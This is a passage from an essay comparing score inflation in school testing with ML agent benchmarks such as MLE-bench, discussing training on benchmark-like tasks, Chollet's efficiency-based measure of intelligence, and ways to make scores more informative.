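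School data shows a small gap of this kind. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared American states' own tests with NAEP, a national test with much lower stakes for schools. Between 2009 and 2024, state test scores rose relative to NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. That is enough to move a median student to the 52nd percentile, and it would add up to 0.25 standard deviations over ten years if the trend continued. Possible causes include teaching to the test, cheating, and real progress on content that only the state tests cover.

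NAEP serves as a control benchmark here and, like many control benchmarks, it is noisy. The researchers estimate the reliability of its two-year trends at 0.49, so about half of the variation between states in those trends is noise.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence that high stakes inflate scores is thin. It counts three main pieces: an experiment in an unnamed school district with unnamed tests, some patterns in scores from a federal program, and a disputed reading of reports from the late 1980s. The later comparisons with NAEP add evidence of a gap but don't identify its cause. MLExpert's gain on MLS-Bench suggests that training on benchmark-like environments doesn't necessarily inflate scores.

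Even if it isn't inflated, a high score after practice on very similar tasks doesn't measure how well the agent would do on unfamiliar work. This matters for research, where the next problem is by definition one that nobody has solved, but it hardly matters for many other jobs. A company that needs monthly sales forecasts, for example, wants an agent that has seen many of them.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) makes a general version of this argument. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, he argued, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks, giving more credit for tasks further from what it has practiced. If one agent wins medals in 60% of contests after practicing on 5,000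 and another matches it after practicing on 50, the second looks more intelligent by this measure, although a customer may have no reason to prefer it.

On Chollet's account, a developer doesn't have to decide whether B is legitimate. Practice on B counts as experience, and the score should be lowered to account for it. Practice on A should lower the score much more, since almost nothing about E is new to an agent that has solved A. But nobody knows whether one attempt at A should count for two attempts at B or two hundred, and finding out would take experiments. Chollet's formal definition depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no one can compute in general.

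A looser version is still practical. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) presents tests for artificial agents based on animal research. It keeps the training and test environments separate and lets each developer design the training. The paper notes that if two agents learned from different curricula, a difference in their scores could reflect the curricula as well as the algorithms. Psychologists who study animals have the same problem. Before they credit an animal with understanding, they consider its earlier training and its familiarity with the apparatus, and they try to rule out other ways it could have succeeded. The equivalent for an ML agent would be to publish a description of its training environments next to its score, so that readers could decide how much to discount the score.

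### Where the comparison with schools breaks down

The literature on school testing is most useful for understanding what can be inferred from a score. In both schools and ML, a test samples a larger body of skills, and practice aimed at the sample weakens conclusions about the rest. Schools and model developers also face similar pressure, because published scores affect a school's reputation or a model's sales. Koretz's other main point, that score inflation requires a predictable test, applies even more strongly to ML benchmarks. Unless they steal the test, teachers have to guess this year's questions from earlier ones, while anyone can download the tasks in MLE-bench, which don't change from year to year.

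His remedy of making tests less predictable should therefore also work for agents. A benchmark could draw on competitions that ended after the model's training, or on tasks its makers keep private. That would rule out A almost completely but do little about B, because next year's image contests will probably have the same template as this year's.

The comparison is weaker on whether practice displaces other learning. A class has a fixed number of hours, so drilling test items takes time from other material, and Koretz's account of score inflation relies heavily on the neglect of that material. A developer with more computing power can add a thousand benchmark-like environments and keep all the others. Training on one thing can still damage performance on another, as it did for SandMLE's imitation-trained models in an unfamiliar harness. But that damage doesn't come from a fixed limit on time,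 and a developer can measure it and often fix it.

Popham condemns item-teaching mainly because a misleading score hides what students haven't learned, so they miss instruction they need. When an agent takes the test, a misleading score instead harms the people who rely on it, such as a customer who buys the wrong model. If those people know exactly how the developer trained the model, much of the objection to B disappears.

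A developer who is willing to pay for a second training run can test whether a practice raises mastery along with the score, by training two copies of one model, one with the practice test and one without. Popham could only argue about this for students, because no teacher can teach the same child twice.
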